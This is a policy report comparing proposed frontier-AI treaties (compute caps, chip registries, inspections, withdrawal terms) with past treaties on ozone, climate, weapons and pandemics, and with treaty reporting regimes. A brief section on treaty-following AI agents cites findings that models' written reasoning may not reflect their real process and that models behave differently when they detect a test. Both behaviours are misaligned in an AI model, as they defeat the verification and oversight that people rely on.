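In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an International Superintelligence Agency checks these declarations and monitors declared sites continuously. Its inspectors can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun a declared job at the agency's own facility to see whether the results match. If the agency cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. The agency monitors chip factories in a similar way, and any factory it cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

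Undeclared sites are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think investigators can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The legal limit of 16 chips is therefore far below what they believe outsiders can reliably detect. To close the gap, both texts rely on sales records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, the last borrowed from the chemical weapons treaty. In the online draft, a party can request an inspection of a suspected site. If a majority of the agency's council approves, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the council raises that number.

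Both texts also restrict research, because better training methods let a developer get the same capability from less computation. The agency would ban or supervise work on more efficient training, new kinds of AI and faster AI chips. It could interview researchers, place auditors in companies and keep track of where former AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Compliance is also hard to verify, since developing a new idea may not require a data centre. They argue that interviews would be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But they also worry about AI that automates AI research, which would make the number of skilled people matter less.

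A party that suspects a breach first asks the accused party for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the online draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. As a last resort, a party with credible evidence may take such action itself, and the council reviews it afterwards.

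The parties would normally supply no AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty, and could take Protective Actions against them as well. The online draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, and the parties promise not to treat them as aggression. But if Borsa stays out, it has made no such promise and may regard an attack on its data centres as an act of war. A threat to attack the United States or China would be hard to believe, since a strike on either would risk a war between nuclear powers.

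The two texts differ most on who decides. The online draft's council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority vote, without vetoes. With a quorum of ten, six votes could lower the training limit for everyone, including the United States and China. Scher and colleagues start with a council of those two countries, each with a veto. Inspectors from both must approve every monitored training run in writing. The two main host states would find this arrangement much easier to accept. But either could probably block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because the council approves such inspections by consensus. The other would then have to rely on its own satellites and spies, which the agreement explicitly allows.

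### Access to chips as the incentive

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies more on trade than on force. The proposal is modelled on nuclear controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards for nuclear sites and inspects them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with them. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Both would build on national regulation. Belfield also proposes a US-led project in which allies and companies would train frontier models together.

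Most declarations would come from companies. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run and would later submit a risk assessment. Belfield takes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for such runs. The largest data centres would give auditors ongoing, anonymised reports on usage. Chipmakers and sellers would report each transfer of an advanced chip to a registry, which could start with only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Belfield doesn't specify reporting intervals. National regulators would check the companies, while the agency would monitor compliance with the common standards. A company that refused to comply might lose the right to build up a large stock of chips, and a state that fell short would lose access to new chips until it complied.

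The two international institutions would grow in phases:

| Phase | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National institutes evaluate new frontier models | Each advanced chip gets an identifier in a registry |
| 2 | The institutes share data and test models together | Companies record who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks |
| 3 | Governments agree on common standards at AI summits | Makers build security features into chips, possibly including location checks |
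| 4 | Monitoring of compliance begins, partly by remote methods | Members withhold chips from states outside the agency |
| 5 | Auditors try out inspections of data centres | |

The location checks measure how long a chip takes to reply to a cryptographic challenge from a server. A chip smuggled from Europe to China replies too late because the signals have farther to travel.

Belfield argues that withholding chips is a strong sanction because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile. Many steps in the supply chain also have only one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. These countries could run the agreement on their own.

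That is also its main limitation. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, which would leave out one of the two main host states. US-led export controls already aim to keep the best chips from China, so a threat to withhold them adds little. A promise to restore access might add more, and Belfield notes that the agreement would offer China a path to looser controls. The United States would also be hard to discipline, because the whole arrangement depends on its cooperation. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would reward smuggling and research into methods that need fewer chips, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent a new divide between privileged and unprivileged states.

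Belfield expects the plan's AI institutions to take years or decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but states agreed on its model text for inspections only in the early 1970s. The plan is modelled on strict treaties, but the chip agreement introduces its sanction only in the last phase, so in practice the plan would develop much like a framework convention.

### When to relax the limits, and how to leave

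A limit on training could outlast its purpose. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that named specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. Finke considers a treaty that caps training computation, in which NATO's members and China are parties, some states with weaker AI stay outside, and no party has the technical means to switch off another's chips.

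Finke uses four criteria to choose a condition for relaxing the cap. *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies try to game it. *Preservation of sovereignty* means a party keeps a plausible way out if its own view of the risk changes. *Verifiability* means everyone can tell whether the world has met the condition, and *precedent* means earlier treaties have used it successfully. Finke ranks the criteria in that order, assuming that states willing to sign would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

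| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
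| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in preparedness, such as AI systems that withstand determined attempts at misuse, is the most accurate basis for relaxing the cap, but nobody can yet define how much progress is enough. A fixed end date is easy to verify but takes no account of the risk, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. Finke recommends a combination in which the cap lasts five years and a new organisation uses that time to propose conditions for relaxing it. These must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it.

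Under this arrangement, a party that wants the cap to end has a reason to reject every condition the organisation proposes. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead. Fewer parties could then hold out, but states outside the group would lose their say in the decision.

A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. To stay ahead, the parties must be free of the cap by the time the data centre is ready, so the notice period should be no longer than the construction. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in around four, and Finke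 uses the shorter time. The notice period would need to be reduced if construction became faster. Only about 28 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods shorter than four months. If no outside state could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead requires a state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip groups before it leaves. The longer notice protects the remaining parties from a former member with full data centres, while Finke's rule protects a party that fears losing its lead to an outsider. A government that believed a rival was about to overtake it would be more likely to break the treaty than to spend a year dismantling its own data centres. This is why Finke ranks sovereignty so high. But four months' notice would leave the other parties little time to respond.

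### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into the AI agents that states use. Such an agent would carry out its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, it would find the relevant articles, compare possible readings, estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if the chance was too high. States might then accept a treaty with fewer intrusive inspections. The main weakness is that the other parties could not be sure the agents worked this way. Studies cited in the article found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that models can behave differently when they detect a test. The other parties would also have to confirm that the agents in use were the ones they had examined. The treaty would therefore still need some form of verification, and inspecting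 what drives a model's behaviour is harder than inspecting a data centre.

### Strict limits compared with a framework

A strict treaty imposes duties soon after it enters into force. Parties to either superintelligence text would have to declare their chips within 120 days of that date, and the ban on large training runs would apply immediately. Under a framework convention, these duties would have to wait for a protocol. But if a strict treaty took six years to get enough ratifications, its duties would begin later than those under a convention that took two years followed by a protocol that took three.

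Ratification is likely to be harder, because host states can see from the beginning what they would lose. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Two nuclear treaties in Finke's survey suggest that the strongest states are more likely to join a treaty that requires less of them. The NPT requires inspections but allowed five nuclear powers to keep their weapons. It has about 190 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal. The later Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires complete disarmament, and none of its 95 signatories has nuclear weapons. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is closer to the second treaty, since the United States and China would have to stop work in which they lead the world. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires less of them, at least if the institutes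 do not read it as a ban.

A strict treaty also has more provisions that can go out of date. The superintelligence texts depend on particular thresholds and on the assumption that dangerous AI needs many chips. The proposals disagree on which way a threshold should move. Belfield expects it to rise so that it covers only the largest new models, while Scher and colleagues would have to lower theirs as training became more efficient. To avoid constant amendments, they would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits for 30 days in an emergency, after which the council has to approve the change. This keeps the rules current, but governments are even harder to win over because they have to accept in advance that others may tighten the limits.

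The two approaches overlap. The safety protocol in the CIGI proposal contains similar bans and monitoring, and Scher and colleagues have planned a staged version of their agreement that begins with transparency. States unwilling to cap training could still put a chip register and advance notice of transfers into a framework convention from the start. A register would reveal some commercial and military secrets, so host states would be reluctant to accept it. But it would not stop anyone from building a model, and a later cap would be very difficult to verify without it.

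## How earlier framework treaties performed

A chip register in a framework convention would be of limited use if states never later added limits. Earlier treaties offer some evidence on whether they would, because governments have used framework conventions since 1980 for ozone, climate, biodiversity, tobacco and conventional weapons. The last column of the table below gives the number of years from the convention's adoption until the later agreement took effect.

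| Convention (adopted; in force) | Later agreement | Adopted | In force | Total wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone: Vienna Convention (March 1985; September 1988) | Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3.8 |
| Climate: UNFCCC (May 1992; March 1994) | Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 12.8 |
| | Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 24.5 |
| Biodiversity (May 1992; December 1993) | Cartagena Protocol, on genetically modified organisms | January 2000 | September 2003 | 11.3 |
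| | Nagoya Protocol, on genetic resources | October 2010 | October 2014 | 22.4 |
| Tobacco (May 2003; February 2005) | Illicit trade protocol | November 2012 | September 2018 | 15.3 |
| Conventional weapons (October 1980; December 1983) | Protocol on blinding lasers | October 1995 | July 1998 | 17.8 |
| | Protocol on explosive remnants of war | November 2003 | November 2006 | 26.1 |

In seven of the eight rows, the detailed rules took more than eleven years to arrive. The column overstates the delay where states had not been trying to agree on rules for that whole time. Blinding lasers, for instance, were not on the agenda when states adopted the weapons convention in 1980, and the three protocols they adopted with it took effect on the same day as the convention.

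In every row except Kyoto, states took longer to agree on a text than to ratify it. An AI convention with an easy rule on entry into force would therefore still face the slower stage of getting states to agree on a protocol.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. When governments negotiated the Vienna Convention, they could not agree on how to limit CFCs. The United States and a few allies wanted to ban them in most spray cans, as American law already did. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its companies room to grow. The convention therefore included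 research and general duties but no controls on CFCs.

Matz-Lück objects that, under a framework convention, a stalemate of this kind will return when states negotiate the protocol. In the ozone negotiations it lasted two and a half years. In the Montreal Protocol, states agreed to cut their consumption of the main CFCs to half of the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s, and later tightened this to a complete phase-out. New scientific evidence partly explains the agreement. In May 1985 British researchers reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, although its cause was still in dispute when states met in Montreal.

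The rest has to do with who made CFCs. A small group of chemical companies in the United States, western Europe and Japan produced most of them, and one American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's total. CFCs brought in only around 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. In 1986 the company dropped its opposition to international limits. It already faced the prospect of stricter American rules, and a treaty would bind its European competitors too.

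DuPont could also expect to sell the replacements for CFCs. Many of them were not yet on the market in 1987, when countries adopted the Montreal Protocol. DuPont had studied candidates in the 1970s and then largely stopped, because they cost more than CFCs and nobody had to buy them. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a demand, which the protocol then did. Substitutes helped the protocol succeed, as people often say, but the protocol also helped bring them to market.

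#### Trade with states outside the protocol

From 1990, the Montreal Protocol barred its parties from importing CFCs from non-parties, and a later amendment barred exports to them from 1993. Parties also agreed to stop importing listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these measures by showing that it complied with the protocol's limits.

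The trade bans gave countries a reason to join, because a country that stayed out would lose access to most of the world's supply and to its best export markets. They also stopped companies from avoiding the limits by moving their factories to a non-party and shipping the gas back. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and a common explanation is that the bans threatened its exports.

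Trade bans have not always led states to join a treaty. The Basel Convention prohibits trade in hazardous waste with non-parties, yet the United States has never ratified it. The convention allows parties to make separate agreements with non-parties, and American companies have continued to trade under them. A ban on selling chips to states outside an AI treaty would be weak if it had a similar exception.

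#### Payments to poorer states

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They used few CFCs but expected to use many more, and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but this did not persuade either government to join. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of switching to substitutes. It started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

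The fund and the trade bans started within about three years of each other, so the dates alone cannot show which one persuaded the latecomers to join.

#### Results

Every UN member state has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and parties have eliminated about 99 percent of the controlled substances. The evidence includes scientists' measurements of these gases in the air as well as the parties' own reports. The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere has fallen since its peak in the 1990s. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

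Some of the reduction would probably have happened without a treaty, since several rich countries had begun to restrict CFCs on their own. The treaty probably had the most effect in developing countries, where CFC use was still growing in the 1980s and the fund paid for the change.

### Climate

States adopted the climate convention seven years after the ozone convention and copied much of its structure. The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997 and required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

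The US Senate voted 95 to 0 against an agreement like the Kyoto Protocol before negotiators had finished the text. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada gave notice in 2011 that it was leaving. Most of the countries that stayed met their targets, in part because the economies of eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990. By 2024, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 percent above their 1990 level.

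The Paris Agreement took effect within eleven months of its adoption, faster than any other agreement in the table. It could do so because each party sets its own target and is legally required to submit it but not to achieve it. Even so, the United States left, rejoined and left again.

Almost none of the conditions that helped in the ozone case were present for climate change. A handful of companies made CFCs, whereas practically every business and household burns fossil fuels or uses electricity generated from them. In the 1990s, fossil fuels had no cheap replacement for most uses. Solar panels and batteries have since become cheap, but mainly because of national subsidies and Chinese manufacturing. Oil companies sold little besides fossil fuels, so they had no equivalent of DuPont's reason to change sides.

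The climate treaties also contain no trade measures against non-parties. The EU now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel, but it does so under its own law, regardless of whether the exporting country is in the Paris Agreement. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and reached that sum only in 2022. The Multilateral Fund began with about $53 million a year, which was enough to cover much of what it had to pay for, while climate finance covers a small part of the cost of replacing an energy system.

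### Biodiversity and tobacco

Important states stayed out of the protocols to both of these conventions. The Cartagena Protocol to the biodiversity convention lets countries assess genetically modified organisms before importing them for release into the environment. The United States, the largest grower of modified crops, never ratified the convention and so cannot join the protocol. Canada and Argentina, two other large exporters, signed the protocol but did not ratify it.

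The protocol took effect without them, but it still affects them to some extent, because an American company selling seed to a party has to satisfy that party's import rules. A frontier AI protocol that host states did not join might work the same way, through the conditions importing states set on sales. In the invented example, Corvia would still have no influence over a model that Northlight kept for its own use.

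More than 180 states and the EU are parties to the tobacco convention, but fewer than half have joined its protocol on illicit trade. That protocol requires states to license manufacturers and track cigarette packets from the factory onwards, which is more work than adopting a general policy. The number of parties to a convention is therefore a poor guide to how many would accept its detailed rules.

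### Conventional weapons and consensus

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that each of its protocols covers one type of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A state cannot join the convention without accepting at least two protocols. The 128 parties decide by consensus. Folha de Pernambuco's *Nações aceitam dialogar sobre uso de robôs com IA para matar* points out that any one country can therefore block an agreement, and that whatever passes tends towards the lowest common denominator.

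Consensus has sometimes produced binding rules. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibited the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies had not yet deployed such weapons widely, and the United States had dropped its opposition a few weeks before the conference. The ban does not cover lasers, such as range-finders, that blind people incidentally. It is the best precedent for banning a technology before it spreads, but few of the states involved thought they needed the weapon.

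Landmines were harder to ban because many armies relied on them. The parties tightened the rules in 1996 without banning mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention, and in 1997 they adopted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

#### Autonomous weapons

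An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human approving each strike. States have discussed such weapons under the convention for 13 years, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cited in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

By September 2026 an expert group had reached consensus on elements of a possible text, but not on whether it would be binding. More than 70 states said they were ready to start treaty negotiations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call for negotiations, as the Red Cross noted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

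The parties held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked them to negotiate a protocol within one year. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the three groups blamed years of stalemate largely on states "weaponizing" the consensus rule. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

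About 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Farge, 2026, *Países vão negociar regulamentação de robôs assassinos até 2028*). Early on 21 November the conference settled on a weaker mandate. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop".

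The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. That is true, but it would take years even if everything goes well. If the parties adopt a protocol at the end of 2028 and ratify it as quickly as the one on lasers, which took two years and nine months, it will take effect in the second half of 2031, some 18 years after the talks began.

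Voting would probably have produced a stronger mandate. Two-thirds of 128 parties is 86, so the roughly 100 supporters would have been enough if nearly all were parties and took part. But the main military powers might have stayed outside the resulting protocol, as they did with the landmine treaty. Consensus keeps those powers in the negotiations by letting them limit what is agreed. The conference also failed to review how states were applying the existing convention, because of procedural disagreements that Nakamitsu regretted. A similar consensus rule in an AI treaty could let a host state obstruct scrutiny as well as new limits.

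### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement is a current example of a treaty that leaves the hardest part until later. WHO members adopted it on 20 May 2025 after three years of negotiation. In committee, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*. The United States had announced that it was leaving WHO and took no part in the final rounds.

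Many of the duties are weakly binding. The text in WHO (2025) requires each party to develop plans for pandemic prevention and surveillance, but "subject to the availability of resources". One of the last disputes was whether companies could be compelled to share their manufacturing know-how. Negotiators ended it with a footnote explaining that transfers "as mutually agreed" are ones both sides undertake willingly, so the agreement itself does not compel anyone to share know-how.

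They could not settle the exchange of pathogens for medicines in this way. Laboratories need samples of a new virus, and its genetic sequence, to develop vaccines and tests. Many of the countries where new diseases appear have few manufacturers, and they waited a long time for vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. The agreement therefore provides for a system in which countries share pathogens quickly and receive part of the benefits. Its only firm number is the 20 percent of production that participating manufacturers must reserve for WHO in a pandemic, half as a donation and half at affordable prices. An annex was to set almost all the other terms.

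The annex was originally due in May 2026. By then, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, developed countries wanted fast access to samples and data, in some versions without identifying the users, and resisted making companies sign enforceable contracts with WHO. Developing countries objected that they would be handing over their pathogens with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines. The two sides also disagreed about production licences and payments linked to companies' revenue. WHO's members extended the deadline to May 2027, with the option of finishing at a special session in 2026, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reported.

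Negotiators have not shown much urgency since they were given more time. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that in September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and that a few delegations saw no reason to rush. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without an annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reported "significant progress" on both access and benefits, and said three more rounds were planned between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms the target of May 2027.

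As of December 2026, the agreement binds no states. According to WHO, states cannot sign it until the World Health Assembly has adopted the annex, and it will then enter into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. By contrast, states could ratify the ozone and climate conventions while they were still negotiating the protocols.

Tying the agreement to its annex was meant to stop rich countries from ratifying the parts they wanted, such as better surveillance of diseases abroad, and then losing interest in sharing vaccines. But it also delays provisions that nobody disputes any longer. Greenup and colleagues warn that the annex could hold the agreement "hostage" and note that the adopting resolution provides no way out if that happens.

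A treaty that covered both AI safety and the sharing of AI's benefits would face the same choice. If states could ratify the safety rules first, poorer countries would have little left to bargain with. If states had to agree on the benefits before ratifying either part, incident reporting might wait years while governments argued about money.

### Which conditions frontier AI shares

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Autonomous weapons | Pandemic Agreement | Frontier AI |
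|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies or states control the source | Yes | No | Partly | No, pathogens can emerge anywhere | Yes, for now |
| Limits leave the main producers with something else to sell | Yes | Mostly no | No | Not applicable | No, if the limit is on capability |
| Pressure on states that stay out | Trade bans | None in the treaties | None | None in force | Possible through chips |
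| Help for poorer states | A fund that covered much of the cost | Late and small | None | A share of medicines, not yet in force | Proposals only |
| Leading states wanted binding limits | The United States did | The United States refused Kyoto | The United States and Russia refused | The United States withdrew | Doubtful |

Frontier AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers, an advantage the climate treaties never had. But its producers would lose more from a cap on capabilities, which in this respect looks more like climate policy for an oil company. DuPont could give up 2 percent of its revenue and sell a replacement, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell except frontier models. No known substitute offers the same capabilities without the risks. The same skill at finding software flaws, for example, makes a model useful to both defenders and attackers.

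Some duties, such as reporting incidents or protecting model weights from theft, cost a developer only a small part of its budget. A company that already performs them may want its competitors to be required to do the same, much as DuPont did. The ozone case is therefore better evidence for a protocol on reporting and security than for one that limits training.

The trade bans would also be harder to copy. They worked in a market where the largest producer's government supported the treaty. Withholding advanced chips could put similar pressure on most countries outside the treaty, but not on the United States, because the measure would depend on US cooperation. Belfield's chip agreement has the same limitation.

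Frontier AI, like autonomous weapons, has military value. The same general-purpose models can write software for a bank or help an army plan an attack, so a government may see limits on them as limits on its defence. The ban on blinding lasers shows that states will sometimes give up a military technology early, but the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons suggest that they are much less willing once they think a technology will matter in war.

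### Choosing cases with hindsight

People who compare these treaties already know how they turned out, which makes it easy to pick out the features of the successful one. The ozone regime had nearly all the favourable conditions and the climate regime had almost none, so comparing them cannot show which condition mattered most. An AI treaty should copy the ozone regime's trade bans if they caused its success, but doing so may achieve little if the cause was DuPont's change of position.

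Another objection is that ozone was an easy problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the benefits of the protocol to Americans, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, were many times the cost. By its estimates, the cuts would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had made them. The protocol is therefore a weak test of what treaties can achieve, because it required a powerful state to do what was already in its interest.

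Ozone may have been a relatively easy problem, but it looked harder in 1985 than it does now. Producers had warned of high costs, Europe and the United States disagreed, and substitutes were not yet on sale. Some of what makes the problem look easy today resulted from regulation. A comparison with AI can avoid hindsight by using only facts that negotiators could have checked in advance: how many companies made the product, how much of their income depended on it, and whether the leading state stood to gain from acting alone. The small number of companies favours a cap on frontier AI, but their dependence on it for income does not. Whether the leading state would gain from acting alone depends on how large its government thinks the risk is, and governments disagree about that far more than they disagreed about the risk of skin cancer.

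Larger samples avoid some of these problems. The review by Hoffman and colleagues, which Villalobos and Maas cite on incentives, combined 224 studies of treaties in many fields. It found that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects, and that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with clear potential to help. It is still hard to tell how much enforcement itself improves compliance, because states are more likely to accept it when they already intend to comply.

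Even these few cases show that a framework convention need not lead to decades of delay. The ozone treaties moved from general duties to a required 50 percent cut in two and a half years. But the framework design does not by itself explain their success, because the climate treaties used the same design and were less successful.

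## How reporting and review work in existing treaties

Regular reporting would be a small burden for a frontier AI developer, so states may agree on it before they agree on any limit. But a report is little use unless someone reads it, has other facts to compare it with, and can act if it is late or false. Treaties on human rights, nuclear safety, chemical weapons, biological weapons and ozone all have regular reports, but they differ greatly in what happens after a government files one.

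### Human rights: questions from independent experts

Nine UN human rights treaties, on subjects such as torture, racial discrimination and disability, each have a committee of independent experts. A government that joins one must usually submit its first report within a year or two and another every four or five years. The committee replies with written questions, and campaign groups send "shadow reports" on what the government left out. A government delegation then answers the committee's questions in public in Geneva, usually over two half-day meetings. The committee publishes its concluding observations, a list of concerns and recommendations, and asks the government to report back on the most urgent ones within a year or two. Many committees also offer a shorter route, in which they ask their questions first and the government's answers serve as its report.

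The recommendations are not binding. If a government never reports, the committee can still review that government using information from other sources, but cannot impose a penalty.

According to the Geneva Academy's *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report* (2020), fewer than 20 percent of states were meeting their reporting duties under human rights treaties. This measure is strict, since a state fails it with one overdue report under any treaty. States owed 569 reports, and another 183 were waiting for review. The committees would have needed about 70 weeks of meetings to review the waiting reports and another 219 weeks for the overdue ones. The system coped only because states were late; if they had all filed, the queue would have been about four times as long.

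Funding has since become scarcer. ISHR, a human rights organisation based in Geneva, describes cancelled sessions, staffing freezes and a backlog of 54 reports, which amounts to a delay of nearly five years. More than 30 states had not yet had their first review. ISHR's *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by civil society groups, says the UN human rights system is in "profound crisis". The committees' chairs have discussed a fixed eight-year calendar of reviews, according to a 2024 status report by the United Nations. The calendar would make the workload predictable, partly because the committees would review each state less often.

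A five-year delay is bad for a report on prison conditions, but it would make a review of frontier AI pointless because the technology changes so quickly. For example, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT five years before December 2026.

### Nuclear safety: questions from other governments

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civil nuclear power plants, the parties review one another, normally every three years. In the latest round, each party had to submit a national report by 1 September 2025. The others could send written questions until 15 December, and answers were due by 16 March 2026. In April the parties met in Vienna in seven groups, each mixing countries with large nuclear programmes and countries with none. Most parties presented their reports and took further questions. The groups then agreed a review of each country, with good practices, challenges and suggestions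 for it to address in its next report.

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 74 of the 98 parties reported on time, 11 reported late and 13 sent nothing, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026). None of those 13 has a nuclear power plant, which makes their missing reports less important. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, reported late. Parties sent one another 5,481 written questions and answered 96 percent of them on time, although 33 parties asked none. The convention has no staff of its own, because the IAEA acts as its secretariat.

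Nobody inspects plants to check the reports, and the convention sets no penalty for a poor one. Countries feel pressure because they have to answer to specialists who regulate similar plants at home. That pressure is limited because the groups adopt each review by consensus, and the country under review, as a member of its group, can hold out for milder wording. In 2026 the groups also applied different standards, despite checklists meant to prevent this. One party told the meeting that it had lost control of a nuclear installation because of armed conflict. Other parties disputed how it had reported on the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, and peer review could not settle the dispute.

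Japan went through four of these reviews before the 2011 Fukushima accident, but its sea defences were still too low for the tsunami that caused the accident. The reviews may have prevented other accidents, but nobody can count them.

### Chemical weapons: declarations and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds inspectors. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, from those with almost no use except in weapons to those that industry uses in large quantities. Each party sets up a national authority, which collects figures from companies under domestic law. Britain's authority is a unit of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero that handles declarations, inspections and licences, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The authority sends its yearly declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical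 Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague within 90 days of the end of the year.

OPCW staff can compare one party's declared exports with another's declared imports. If Britain declares selling 50 tonnes of a chemical to a country that declares buying 30, somebody has made a mistake or is hiding something. Inspectors then visit a sample of sites. In 2024 they carried out all 200 planned industrial inspections, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Of these, 137 were at plants that make chemicals outside the three schedules.

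Many declarations arrive late, although the convention legally requires them. For 2024, 76 parties filed by the deadline and 101 had filed a year later, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium missed the deadline by one day and Kuwait by 364. For 2025, 72 parties filed on time. Comparing these figures with the convention's 193 parties understates compliance, because many parties have no relevant industry.

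All this costs far more than peer review. The OPCW (2025) approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. The money pays for 210 industrial inspections in 2026, and the OPCW plans 241 for 2027. Thirty-two parties were behind on their contributions.

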